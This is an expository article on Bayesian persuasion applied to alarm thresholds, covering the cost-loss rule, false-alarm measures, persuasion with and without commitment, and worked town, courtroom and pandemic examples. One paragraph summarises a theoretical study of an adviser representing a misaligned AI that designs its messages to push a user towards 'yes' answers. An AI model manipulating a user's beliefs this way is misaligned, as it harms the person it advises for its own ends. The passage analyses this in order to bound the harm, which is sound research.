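# Bayesian Persuasion and the Design of Alarm Thresholds

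## When a warning is worth acting on

Bayesian persuasion is an economic theory of how one party can change what another does by choosing what information the other receives. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) gave the theory its standard form in *Bayesian Persuasion*. A "sender" picks a rule for releasing information, and a "receiver", who knows the rule and what the sender wants, then decides how to act. Warnings fit this model well. The sender is the warner, such as a storm forecaster, a volcano observatory or a company that tests its own AI models for dangerous abilities, and it has to choose how readily to sound an alarm. The receiver is the audience, which can take that choice into account.

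The warner chooses an alarm rule, which gives the probability that each kind of evidence triggers an alarm. A forecaster who warns at the faintest sign catches almost every storm but often sends people to shelter unnecessarily, while one who waits for near certainty raises few false alarms but misses more storms. How strongly people should respond to an alarm depends on this rule, how probable the hazard was beforehand, and how burdensome the precautions are.

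### The cost-loss rule

According to *Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting*, the meteorologist described the audience for forecasts in 1919 and 1922 by a single ratio, the cost of protection divided by the value at risk without it. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson derives the rule for when to act from this ratio.

Suppose protective action costs C whether or not the hazard arrives, and an unprotected hazard causes a loss L, which the action would have prevented entirely. Let q be the probability of the hazard. Acting costs C for certain. Doing nothing costs L with probability q, which is qL on average. Acting is at least as cheap when C ≤ qL, or

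q ≥ C/L.

The cost-loss ratio, C/L, is the audience's action threshold, the lowest hazard probability at which the audience prefers to act. If protection prevents only part of the damage, L is the part it prevents. For example, shutters that cost 25 and prevent 80 of the 100 in damage give a threshold of 25/80, or about 0.31.

Suppose a town faces a hazard in one period out of ten. Protective action costs 25 and an unprotected hazard costs 100, so the action threshold is 0.25 (25/100). The town's prior, the probability it gives the hazard before hearing any warning, is 0.10. This is below the threshold, so the town does nothing by default and loses 10 per period on average (0.10 × 100), compared with 25 if it always protected itself. With perfect information, it would act only when the hazard was coming, at an average cost of 2.5 per period (0.10 × 25). A warning service can therefore be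 worth at most 7.5 per period to this town.

In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) gave some of their laboratory subjects the same cost of 25 and loss of 100, but with a hazard that struck half the time on average. (The other subjects faced a cost of 75.) With a prior of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.25, a sensible person in the low-cost group protects unless given a reason not to. Only an all-clear (a message meant to make the audience refrain from protective action, or stop it) can change that person's behaviour, whereas in the town it takes an alarm.

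A threshold of 0.25 is fairly high for weather. Richardson lists estimates of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. People with thresholds that low should act even when the hazard will probably not happen.

Richardson names two limits of the rule. It treats every consequence as a number, and it assumes that the audience cares only about average expense. Someone who fears a ruinous month more than a string of small costs should accept more alarms. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, works through 30 days of forecasts for a hazard with a daily probability of 1/30 and a cost-loss ratio of 1/10. The average loss was lowest when the forecaster raised an alarm on 8% of the safe days, but making the worst months as mild as possible required alarms on 23% of them.

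### Three measures of an alarm rule

Suppose the town's warner has instruments that are good but imperfect. Over 1,000 periods the results look like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No hazard | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of hazards that an alarm preceded (80 out of 100, or 0.80). The false-alarm rate is the share of safe periods in which an alarm sounded (90 out of 900, or 0.10). The false-alarm ratio is the share of alarms that no hazard followed (90 out of 170, or 0.53). The rate and the ratio are the same 90 false alarms divided by different totals. Because safe periods far outnumber alarms, a warner can stay quiet in nine out of ten safe periods even though more than half of its alarms are false.

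The false-alarm ratio and the false-alarm rate differ more when the hazard is rare. In 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts, which *The Finley Affair* (Murphy 1996) sets out in full. He forecast a tornado 100 times and was wrong 72 times, so his false-alarm ratio was 0.72. His false-alarm rate was under 0.03, because there were 2,752 occasions without a tornado. Finley reported that more than 95% of his forecasts were correct. A critic, G. K. Gilbert, replied within two months that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Finley's alarms were still informative, because tornadoes occurred on 28% of the occasions for which he forecast one and on only 1.8% of all occasions.

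Writers often confuse the false-alarm ratio with the false-alarm rate. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) give a national "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for US tornado warnings in 2003, meaning that about one warning in four came true. This report calls that figure a ratio, because a false-alarm rate of 0.76 would mean that warnings were issued on about three out of four days without a tornado.

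### Bayes' rule and the averaging constraint

What the audience needs when it hears an alarm is the posterior, the probability of the hazard given what it has just heard. Bayes' rule supplies it. With a prior p, a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F, the posterior after an alarm is

pH / (pH + (1 − p)F).

The posterior probability of a hazard after an alarm is the chance of a hazard with an alarm divided by the chance of any alarm. For the town this is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 0.47, which matches the table, where 80 of the 170 alarms came with a hazard. This posterior always equals one minus the false-alarm ratio.

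Since 0.47 is above 0.25, the town should act on the alarm. It then pays 25 in each of the 170 alarm periods and loses 100 in each of the 20 that the warner missed, an average of 6.25 per period. The average would be 10 without warnings and 2.5 with perfect information, so this warner provides half the savings a perfect one would.

Now suppose the warner's false-alarm rate rises to 0.40, with no gain in hits. There are 360 false alarms and 80 correct ones, so the posterior after an alarm drops to 0.18 and the town should ignore the alarm. Obeying it would cost 13 per period, which is worse than having no warner.

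Stephenson gives the general condition. Following alarms beats doing nothing when H/F exceeds

[r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − p) / p],

where r is the cost-loss ratio. With the town's numbers the expression equals 3, so an alarm has to be at least three times as likely in a dangerous period as in a safe one. (At exactly 3 the town is indifferent.) The original warner manages a ratio of 8 and the jumpy one a ratio of 2. If the hazard were ten times rarer, with a prior of 0.01, the bar would rise to 33, and even the better warner's alarms would leave the probability at 7.5%, too low to act on. Instruments that serve well for a common hazard can be useless for a rare one with the same stakes.

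The audience also learns from silence. In the table, 830 periods pass without an alarm and the hazard occurs in 20 of them, so the posterior after silence is about 0.024, well under the prior of 0.10. The audience hears an alarm 17% of the time and silence 83% of the time, so the weighted average of its two posteriors is 0.17 × 0.47 + 0.83 × 0.024, or 0.10, the same as the prior.

Under any alarm rule, a rational audience's posteriors must average back to its prior. Little (2023) explains in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* that if people expected a warner to leave them more worried on average, they should already be that worried. So if an alarm raises their estimate of the danger, silence must lower it, and no choice of wording can make them more fearful on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove the converse, that any set of posteriors that averages back to the prior can come from some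 rule. The averaging constraint is therefore the only limit Bayes' rule puts on what a warner can make its audience believe.

This constraint limits the town's average belief but not how often it acts. The town acts only once its belief that a hazard is coming reaches 0.25. With no warner, it never acts. With the warner in the table, it acts in 17% of periods, although hazards arrive in only 10% of them and its average belief is unchanged. A warner who wants as much protective action as possible can raise that share further by adding false alarms until the town is barely willing to respond.

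### Cheap talk, disclosure and persuasion

Whether a warner can get away with that depends on what stops it from saying whatever it likes.

In cheap talk, the warner sees the evidence and can send any message without penalty, and the audience can't check it. If the town's warner wants people to take shelter whatever the instruments show, it will sound the alarm every time. The alarm will then carry no information, and the town, left with its prior of 0.10, will stay at home. Little proves the general result that a cheap-talk sender who cares only about getting the audience to act more persuades nobody. Cheap talk can inform the audience when the two sides want some of the same things. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) shows that the better-informed party then reports only a coarse category, such as "low", "medium" or "high". Under their assumptions, the audience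 learns more and does better the closer the two sets of preferences are. In Little's simpler model, where news is only good or bad, the sender puts some weight on getting its way and the rest on the audience's welfare. Honest reporting is possible as long as getting its way has no more than half the weight.

Disclosure is different because the evidence can be checked. The warner may withhold a seismograph trace or a laboratory result but cannot forge one. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, reviews the theory for markets, where sellers decide which facts about a product to show buyers. Little traces how a suspicious audience prevents warners who want action from publishing only the frightening readings. Suppose the strength of the evidence is a number from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and the warner publishes only readings above one half. The audience then takes silence to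 mean a reading between 0 and one half, which averages one quarter. A warner with a reading of 0.4 would rather publish it than have the audience assume 0.25. Once such warners publish, the audience takes silence to mean an even lower reading, so warners with somewhat lower readings publish too, and this continues until all the readings are out. This requires the audience to be sure the warner has a reading, since a warner who might have no data can stay quiet without revealing much.

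In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of persuasion, the warner commits to an alarm rule before it sees the evidence, and the audience knows the rule. The warner cannot distort or suppress the result, so it can influence the audience only by choosing which tests to run, how fine a scale to report on, and how often a doubtful reading will count as an alarm. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the examples of schools that choose a coarse grading policy and clinical trials, whose investigators must register the design before enrolling patients. Commitment is a strong assumption, because without it the warner will want to sound the alarm even when the evidence shows no danger, and the model becomes one of cheap talk. The case is still useful as an upper bound, since they also show that a sender with commitment does at least as well as the same sender could in any other communication game.

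The label "Bayesian persuasion" usually refers to this last case alone. Little finds this usage unfortunate, because audiences in the other models also follow Bayes' rule. The models differ in whether the warner is bound to a rule and whether the audience can verify its messages. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) covers all of these cases in a single model by varying those two features.

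All of this theory assumes that the audience starts from the same prior as the warner, knows its own costs, understands the warner's strategy and applies Bayes' rule without error. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) shows how far an ordinary crowd may fall short of this. It prices the villagers' response in Aesop's fable at $60 (six people for an hour) and the sheep at risk at $600, which gives an action threshold of 0.1. A boy who cried whenever he thought the chance of a wolf was at least 10% would have helped the village even if nine in ten of his cries were false, but the villagers stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

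Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overrate the villagers' rationality. A more charitable reading is that nobody had told the villagers the boy's rule for crying wolf, so they had to guess it from his record. Even then they were hasty, because if each cry carried only a 10% chance of a wolf, an honest boy would raise three false alarms in a row about 73% of the time.

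## The alarm rule that moves an audience most often

The villagers in the fable had to guess the boy's rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow ask how much a warner can influence an audience that knows the rule and reasons correctly. Their opening example is a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted.

### The prosecutor and the judge

A judge must convict or acquit a defendant. She values a correct verdict at 1 and a wrong one at 0, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, her action threshold. The prosecutor values a conviction at 1 and an acquittal at 0, whatever the truth. Both start with a prior probability of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses, but by law he must report whatever the investigation finds.

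With no investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict the 30% of defendants who are guilty. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the prosecutor does better with a less accurate investigation. Out of 100 defendants, his best investigation points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the evidence points to guilt, the judge knows that the chance of guilt is exactly one half, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% of all defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

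The judge is not deceived. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. Without an investigation she would acquit everyone and also be right 70 times, so she is no worse off. The prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as he would from an honest investigation. The harm falls on the 30 innocent people who are convicted, whose interests count only through the judge's.

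The prosecutor can do this because evidence that makes the judge more suspicious in some cases has to make her less suspicious in others, and he loses nothing in those other cases, since she would have acquitted the defendants anyway. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can gain in this way whenever there is some news he would like to share and a small change in the audience's belief would not change its default choice.

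### The town's false alarms

The same reasoning applies to the town, which has a prior of 0.10, a protection cost of 25 and an action threshold of 0.25. Suppose the warner has perfect instruments and wants only for the town to take protective action as often as possible.

The warner will certainly sound the alarm before every real hazard. It can also add false alarms, as long as the town still finds it worthwhile to respond. If it sounds the alarm in a share x of safe periods, the posterior after an alarm is

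0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90x),

and this stays at or above 0.25 as long as x is no more than 1/3. So the best rule for this warner is to alarm in every dangerous period and in one safe period out of three. Over 1,000 periods it gives these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| No hazard | 300 | 600 | 900 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Alarms sound 40% of the time, and 75% of them are false. The town obeys them all, so it pays 25 in 400 of every 1,000 periods, or 10 per period on average, the same as it paid with no warnings. A perfect and honest warner would have saved it 7.5 per period. Under this rule, the town spends that whole amount on protection against hazards that never come (300 false alarms at 25 each, spread over 1,000 periods).

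The town was better off with the imperfect instruments described earlier, when its loss was 6.25 per period. A disinterested warner with poor instruments can be worth more to an audience than a perfectly informed one that wants the audience to act whether or not there is danger.

The town's gain is zero whenever the prior p is below the cost-loss ratio r. The warner can then sound alarms in a share p/r of periods, and each alarm costs the town C. Since r is C/L, the average cost is C × p/r = pL, which is the town's expected loss with no protection and doesn't depend on C. If the town halved its cost of sheltering to 12.5, its threshold would fall to 0.125, the warner would double the alarms to 80% of periods, and the town's average cost would still be 10.

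The false-alarm ratio under this rule is 1 − r, so it depends only on the audience's threshold. For the orchard owners on Richardson's list, with thresholds of 0.02 to 0.05, 95% to 98% of the alarms would be false. Audiences with cheap precautions will get the highest share of false alarms from a warner who uses this rule, though they would also tolerate the highest share from an honest warner.

A rational audience can always ignore the warner, so on average the warnings can't leave it worse off than having none. Kamenica and Gentzkow infer that if real persuaders systematically harm their audiences, those audiences are probably not fully rational.

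The audience might do somewhat better if it faces several hazards at once. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study an audience that has to guess yes or no on several questions and an informed adviser, meant to represent a misaligned AI, that wants as many yeses as possible. If the questions are independent, the adviser can run a separate rule for each, and the audience gains nothing. If the answers are correlated, a message about one question also gives the audience information about the others. The adviser may then be unable to keep the audience's belief on every question at the minimum needed for a yes, so the audience can keep part of the gain. Yachbes and Tardos prove that the audience's score can never exceed 1.5 times what it would get unaided, and they construct a case with six questions where it reaches 39/31, or about 1.26 times.

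### The concave closure

Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method for finding the best rule uses a graph. The horizontal axis is the audience's belief, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the warner's payoff at that belief. In the town example, the warner's payoff is 1 if the town acts and 0 if it doesn't, so the graph is a step, with height 0 for beliefs below 0.25 and height 1 from 0.25 up.

An alarm rule leaves the town with one belief after an alarm and another after silence, and each belief corresponds to a point on the graph. The two beliefs, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the prior of 0.10. The warner's average payoff is the same weighted average of the two points' heights, which equals the height at 0.10 of the straight line between them.

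A perfectly honest rule produces beliefs of 0 and 1. The line between those points has a height of 0.10 at the prior, so the town acts 10% of the time. The warner wants the line that is highest at the prior. That line runs from height 0 at a belief of 0 to height 1 at a belief of 0.25, the lowest belief at which the town acts. Its height at the prior is 0.40, so the town acts 40% of the time.

Repeating this for every possible prior traces out a new curve, which rises in a straight line until the belief reaches 0.25 and then stays flat at height 1. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this curve the concave closure. It is the lowest curve that never bends upwards and never falls below the original graph, like a string pulled tight over the top of the step. The warner can gain by designing information wherever the closure lies above the graph. The two coincide from 0.25 onwards, because a town with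 a belief that high already takes shelter by default. A warner who wants action has no reason to tell such a town anything.

The best alarm rule here depends on the town's choice being all or nothing. If the town instead bought sandbags in proportion to how likely it thought a flood was, no alarm rule could change the average number it bought, because no rule can change its average belief. If purchases rose faster and faster as that belief grew, the warner would do best to reveal everything, and if they levelled off, to reveal nothing.

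Kamenica and Gentzkow work through a case of this graded kind, in which a lobbyist decides whether to pay for a study that will influence a well-meaning politician. The politician picks a policy on a sliding scale, and the lobbyist prefers a mixture of what is best for society and a fixed extreme position. If what is best for society has more than half the weight in that mixture, the lobbyist commissions a study that reveals everything. If it has less than half, the lobbyist commissions no study. The extremity of the fixed position makes no difference. A partly revealing study is never the uniquely best choice, which is hard to reconcile with evidence that industry-funded research tends to favour its sponsors. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the audience isn't fully rational, that sponsors can distort results after the fact, or that the real payoffs differ from those in the example.

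### Certain safety and barely credible danger

Two features of the best rule hold well beyond the town and the courtroom. When the audience does what the warner likes least, it is certain that this action is right. When it does what the warner wants while still uncertain, it is indifferent between acting and not acting. For warnings, this means that there is definitely no hazard when no alarm sounds, and that every alarm raises the audience's probability of a hazard just to the threshold at which it will act.

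A warner can improve any rule that lacks these features. Suppose a warner with perfect instruments sounded the alarm before only 80 of the 100 hazards and in 90 of the 900 safe periods. If it also sounded the alarm before the other 20 hazards, there would be 190 alarms instead of 170, and each would be more believable, because the posterior would rise from 0.47 to 0.53. So a warner who wants action sounds the alarm before every hazard. But 0.53 is far more than the town needs. The warner can therefore sound the alarm in another 210 safe periods before the posterior falls to 0.25, the lowest at which the town will act.

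The second argument assumes that an indifferent audience does what the warner wants. This assumption simplifies the argument and has little effect on the result. If the town acted only when it strictly preferred to, the warner could sound the alarm in 33% of safe periods instead of a third of them. The posterior after an alarm would be 0.252, and alarms would sound 39.7% of the time.

A more serious weakness is that the audience has so little at stake in obeying. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that after hearing that the investigation points to guilt, the judge would benefit from even a little more evidence. The same is true of a resident who hears the alarm and can look out of the window. A sign of fair weather only slightly more likely on safe days would be enough to keep that resident at home, so a warner who expected people to check would have to design its rule differently. Laboratory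 experiments have tested whether people respond to alarms this weak even when they can't check.

### When the warner has only a forecast

So far we have assumed that the warner knows whether the hazard is coming. Most warners know only its probability, which changes the form of the best rule.

Suppose the warner sees a forecast that is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. A hazard follows 60% of forecasts of 0.6, and likewise for every other value. Protection costs 75 and an unprotected hazard costs 100, so the action threshold is 0.75. The prior is 0.5, the average forecast, so by default the audience does nothing and loses 50 per period on average.

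The warner's best rule is now to sound the alarm whenever the forecast is above a cutoff, here 0.5, and never below it. The alarm then sounds half the time, and the forecasts that trigger it average 0.75, just enough to make the audience act.

The audience's expected gain from acting on a forecast q is 100q − 75, so it gains 15 at a forecast of 0.9 and loses 15 at 0.6. If both forecasts lead to the same alarm, the gain offsets the loss and the audience is willing to act. The gains come only from forecasts above 0.75, which limits how many lower forecasts the warner can include. Forecasts just under 0.75 cause the smallest losses, so the warner gets the most alarms by including those first and working down until the losses equal the gains, which happens at 0.5. Alarming at random among the low forecasts, as the town's warner did in safe periods, would reach that limit with fewer alarms.

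Only the average forecast behind an alarm matters to this audience, because its gain from acting rises linearly with the probability. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) work out which averages a rule can produce in *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion*. A rule can group forecasts together, which pulls the averages towards the middle, but it can't spread the averages further apart than the forecasts themselves.

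Under this rule, the forecasts that trigger alarms average 0.75, which meets the audience's threshold, but the lowest is 0.5. Half of all alarms go out on forecasts between 0.5 and 0.75, and the audience would not act on these if it could see them. An outsider who noticed that three alarms in four came true might conclude that the warner waits until it is 75% sure, when it needs only a forecast of 0.5. A warner who did wait for 0.75 would be right about seven times in eight, because the forecasts behind its alarms would average 0.875.

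Silence also no longer guarantees safety, since a hazard follows a quarter of the silent periods. But it does guarantee that the forecast was below 0.5, so the audience would have stayed put even if it had seen the number.

The audience's average cost per period is the same as before. It pays 75 in half the periods and loses 100 in the one period in eight when a hazard arrives without an alarm, for an average of 37.5 + 12.5 = 50. If it saw every forecast, its average cost would be about 46.9.

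Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same pattern in a firm that lets customers try a product before they buy. The firm's best trial convinces some people that the product is not for them and leaves the rest barely willing to pay for it. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that a car salesman who admits that some buyers should look elsewhere gains credibility with the others, and that the ideal salesman would use all of that credibility to sell to them.

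### A warner who partly shares the audience's interests

All of these warners care only about getting people to act, but few real warners are like this. A storm forecaster may want people to be more careful than they are and still think it wasteful to close a city over a 5% chance of snow.

*Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2016) begins with a warner who knows the audience's threshold, r, and has mixed motives. Whenever the audience acts, the warner gets 1 plus a weight, w, times the audience's own gain, measured as a fraction of the loss L. The warner's own threshold, the lowest forecast at which it would want the audience to act, is r − 1/w. If the audience would act on alarms issued at that threshold, the warner uses it as the cutoff. Otherwise, the warner uses the lowest cutoff at which the audience will still act on alarms.

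In the forecast example, 0.5 is the lowest cutoff at which the audience still acts on an alarm. A warner whose own threshold is 0.6 prefers to alarm only at 0.6 and above. The forecasts that trigger its alarms average 0.8, and the audience needs an average of only 0.75 to act, so it gains by acting on them. The table gives the audience's cost per period for warners with different thresholds of their own.

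| Warner's own threshold | Cutoff it uses | Share of periods with an alarm | Average forecast behind an alarm | Audience's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (wants only action) | 0.5 | 50% | 0.75 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.75 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.80 | 48 |
| 0.75 (same as audience) | 0.75 | 25% | 0.875 | 46.9 |

The audience therefore gains nothing unless the warner's own threshold is above 0.5. The warner in the second row cares somewhat about the audience but behaves exactly like the one in the first row, who doesn't care at all. In Kolotilin and colleagues' formula, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a weight of 4, and at any lower weight the warner's goodwill makes no difference to the alarms the audience hears.

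With perfect instruments the change is more abrupt. The town's warner then gains from a false alarm only if it wants people to shelter when it knows no hazard is coming, as someone who sells shelters might. A warner who is merely more cautious than the town would not want that and would sound no false alarms, which would lower the town's cost from 10 to 2.5. So an over-cautious warner sounds too many alarms only when its evidence is uncertain, which in practice is nearly always.

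Kamenica and Gentzkow show that bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can lead to less information as well as more. In the forecast example, a warner who moves towards the audience raises its cutoff, and its alarms become more useful. If the audience moves towards the warner instead, the cutoff falls and the alarms become less useful. When the audience's threshold for acting drops from 0.75 to 0.6, a warner who only wants the audience to act can lower the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.2 and alarm 80% of the time. Once the threshold is 0.5 or lower, the audience acts without any warning, and the warner has no reason to tell it anything.

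### When the audience overlooks some of the harm

A warner can also have a lower threshold than its audience because the audience ignores damage to others. Suppose that in the forecast example an unprotected house does another 25 of damage to its neighbours when the hazard strikes. The household ignores this and keeps its threshold of 75/100. A well-meaning warner who counts everyone's losses has a threshold of 75/125, or 0.6, which makes it the warner in the third row of the table.

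Publishing the forecasts would lead households to act only when the forecast is 0.75 or higher, at a total cost of about 53.9 per period, including the neighbours' losses. Keeping the forecasts private and sounding an alarm at 0.6 or higher lowers the total to 52.5. Every household is also somebody's neighbour, so each is better off hearing only the alarm. This works only if nobody else publishes the forecasts, because a household that saw a forecast of 0.65 would ignore the alarm.

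People can overlook harm to their own future selves in much the same way. *Information Nudges and Self-Control* (Mariotti, Schweizer and colleagues, 2021) models a person who has two chances to consume something that is pleasant now and may do damage later. The person is present-biased, meaning they count anything in the future at only a fraction of its value. In the paper's worked example, the pleasure is worth 1, the damage would be a loss of 3, and the fraction is one half.

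On each occasion, the person compares a pleasure of 1 with a possible damage of 3 that counts for half, and so consumes if the risk is below 2/3. Viewed from the start, the damage from each occasion counts for half, but so does the pleasure of the second, so consuming twice is worthwhile only if the risk is below 1/2. People with risks between 1/2 and 2/3 would like at the start to abstain, but if they knew their exact risk they would consume both times.

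A warner who takes the view from the start can help them by giving the same warning to everyone whose risk is above 1/2. If all risks from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the people warned have an average risk of 3/4. That is above 2/3, so they abstain. Measured from the start, the average benefit per person is 0.375 under this rule, 0.333 if people learn their exact risk, and 0 if they get no information.

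Sometimes the warning a well-meaning warner would like to give isn't credible. If the future counted for 0.4 instead of 0.5, people would abstain only at an average risk of 0.83 or more, although at the start they would have wanted a warning at any risk above 0.58. The average risk among everyone above 0.58 is 0.79, so nobody would heed a warning sent to that whole group. The warner has to raise its cutoff to 0.67, and people between 0.58 and 0.67 don't get the warning they would have wanted. Mariotti and colleagues conjecture, without testing it, that this could be why warnings about alcohol work best when they address the most vulnerable groups, such as pregnant women, although many others would also do well to drink less.

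They also consider a health authority that cares only about abstinence. In the original example it would lower the cutoff to 1/3, so that its warnings averaged exactly 2/3. This is again a just-willing alarm. People gain nothing from it by their preferences at the moment of choice, but by their preferences at the start they gain 0.333, the same as from full information. So an alarm's benefit can depend on which of a person's preferences one counts. In the opposite case, a lobbyist for the product would issue no warning at all, since without one everybody consumes.

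De Véricourt, Gurkan and Wang (2021), in *Informing the Public About a Pandemic*, find that a government in an epidemic has an incentive to exaggerate the severity of the disease if it puts health far ahead of the economy, and to downplay it if its priorities are the opposite. As the economic damage falls more unequally across the population, the government exaggerates less and downplays more.

In Hu and Zhou's *Disclosure in Epidemics* (2020), even an authority that wants only the best for everyone conceals some information about how severe a disease is. People decide whether to go to hospital without considering that they may be taking a bed from someone more likely to be infected. If they believe the disease is severe enough, more people come than the hospitals can admit, and beds go to whoever happens to get one. For a middle band of severities, some below the level at which hospitals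 overflow and some above it, the authority therefore reveals only that the severity is in the band. People then come in numbers that exactly fill the hospitals. The authority announces lower severities and the very highest ones. Concealing the highest would also require widening the band downwards, which would frighten too many people into hospital when the disease was mild. Better-equipped hospitals don't simply lead to more openness, because the band moves upwards and the authority hides some higher severities that it would previously have announced.

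Hu and Zhou introduce their paper with remarks from June 2020 by Anthony Fauci, a leading US public health official, on why the government had not told people to wear masks at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Fauci said that masks were in very short supply and officials were worried that health workers would go without. The motive fits the model well, but the model's public knows in advance which severities the authority will blur and can allow for it, whereas Americans in early 2020 had no announced rule for interpreting the advice.

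## What holds a warner to its rule

An announced alarm rule helps an audience only if the warner follows it after seeing the readings. Under the best rule for the town's warner, it stays quiet in 600 of every 1,000 periods, but if the town obeys alarms, the warner does better by sounding one in those periods too. If nothing prevents this, its alarms become cheap talk, and the town ignores them and never shelters, instead of sheltering in 40% of periods.

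A warner gains from anything that binds it to its rule. For example, hazard agencies seek this commitment by publishing criteria for their alert levels, and AI developers seek it through frameworks that name the abilities that will trigger safeguards.

Some warners don't need to commit to a rule. In the forecast example, the audience acts if the forecasts behind an alarm average at least 0.75. A warner whose own threshold is 0.6 uses that as its cutoff whether or not it has promised to, and the audience acts on its alarms. Without a commitment, a warner whose own threshold is 0.4 would sound the alarm for every forecast of 0.4 or above. Those forecasts average only 0.7, so the audience would ignore the alarm. This warner has to commit to a cutoff of 0.5 to have any influence.

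Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion*, propose a modest test of whether a sender will keep its word. The rule should never require a message that leaves the sender worse off than if it had given no information. In their example of a rule that fails, a credit agency wants a lender to approve loans. The lender makes small loans by default and large ones to borrowers it is sure of. The agency's best rule exposes every bad borrower, who then gets no loan instead of a small one, and the lender may doubt that the agency will follow the rule. The town's rule passes because silence leaves the town at home, where it would have been anyway. But passing isn't enough to make the warner trustworthy, since it would still gain by replacing silence with an alarm.

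### A warner who sometimes breaks its rule

A warner that usually keeps to its rule falls between full commitment and none. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models this case as an institution that delivers its official report with probability x and otherwise releases whatever message its superiors choose. The audience sees the message but can't tell whether it is the official report.

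Suppose the town's warner follows its rule with probability x and otherwise sounds the alarm regardless. If the rule includes false alarms in a share f of safe periods, an alarm sounds in a safe period with probability xf + (1 − x). The town obeys only if this is no more than 1/3, so

f ≤ 1 − 2/(3x).

At x = 0.8, the rule may call for a false alarm in one of every six safe periods, which is 15% of all periods. Over 1,000 periods, the warner follows the rule in 800, giving 80 correct alarms and 120 false ones. In the other 200 it always sounds the alarm, and 20 of those alarms are correct. That makes 400 alarms, 100 of them correct, so the posterior probability of danger after an alarm is 0.25.

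| Chance that the warner follows its rule | False alarms the rule may include (share of periods) | Share of periods in which the town shelters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 23% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 15% | 40% |
| 2/3 | 0% | 40% |
| Below 2/3 | No rule works | 0% |

As the warner becomes less reliable, it has to announce a stricter rule, but it loses no influence as long as x is at least 2/3. At 2/3 the rule allows no false alarms, so the warner cannot make it any stricter. If x falls further, the town stops listening. Lipnowski and colleagues call such a sudden loss of influence a collapse of trust and show that one can occur, for some prior and some level of credibility, whenever the sender would gain from commitment.

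At x = 2/3, the announced rule is completely honest, but three in four alarms are false, all of them issued in periods when the warner ignored the rule. An audience that judged the warner by its announced rule would greatly overestimate how reliable its alarms are.

A warner must be more reliable when the hazard is rarer. With a prior of 0.01 instead of 0.10, and the same costs, the town would ignore alarms once x fell below 0.97. If the warner broke its rule in only one period out of twenty, its false alarms would far outnumber the real ones.

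The town gains nothing from the stricter rules, since it pays an average of 10 per period in every row. That isn't true of all audiences. In Lipnowski and colleagues' main example, a head of state wants a firm to invest and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if it puts the chance of a good economy at 3/4 or more, nothing if it puts it below 1/4, and 1 otherwise. With full credibility, the bank's best report gives a favourable verdict in three-quarters of good times and one-quarter of bad ones. The firm then invests 2 after a favourable verdict and 1 after an unfavourable one, and its expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report.

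If the head of state can interfere a third of the time, the firm won't make the large investment based on that report. The best official report now reveals the truth, and average investment falls from 1.5 to 1.33, but the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. The firm gains because the fully credible bank's bad news was vague, and the bank has to be more candid when its report is in doubt. In the town's case, silence already meant certain safety, so there was no room for more candour.

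### Evidence that the audience can check

A warner who can't make a binding promise may be able to show its evidence instead. Kamenica and Gentzkow's result still holds without a promise if the audience can see which test the warner ran and the warner can't falsify the outcome, because the audience will treat a withheld outcome as bad news for the warner.

A warner is easier to hold to a rule that involves no randomness. Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, describe a result by Titova and Zhang for senders who care only about the audience's action and already hold verifiable evidence. Such a sender can do as well as one who can commit to a rule, provided that some best rule involves no randomness and the sender never gains by revealing everything. The cutoff rule in the forecast example meets these conditions. A warner who can prove that its forecast is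 at least 0.5, without showing the number, needs no promise, because a warner with a forecast of 0.4 can't produce the proof. The town's warner can't rely on evidence in this way, because it sounds its false alarms when its instruments show no danger, and the evidence would reveal that.

Arieli and Stewart's own model covers a harder case where nobody sees the warner run its tests. The warner runs as many as it can and publishes only the results it likes, and the audience doesn't know how many it can run. One might expect this to destroy the warner's credibility, as it would for a drug company that ran trials until one came out well.

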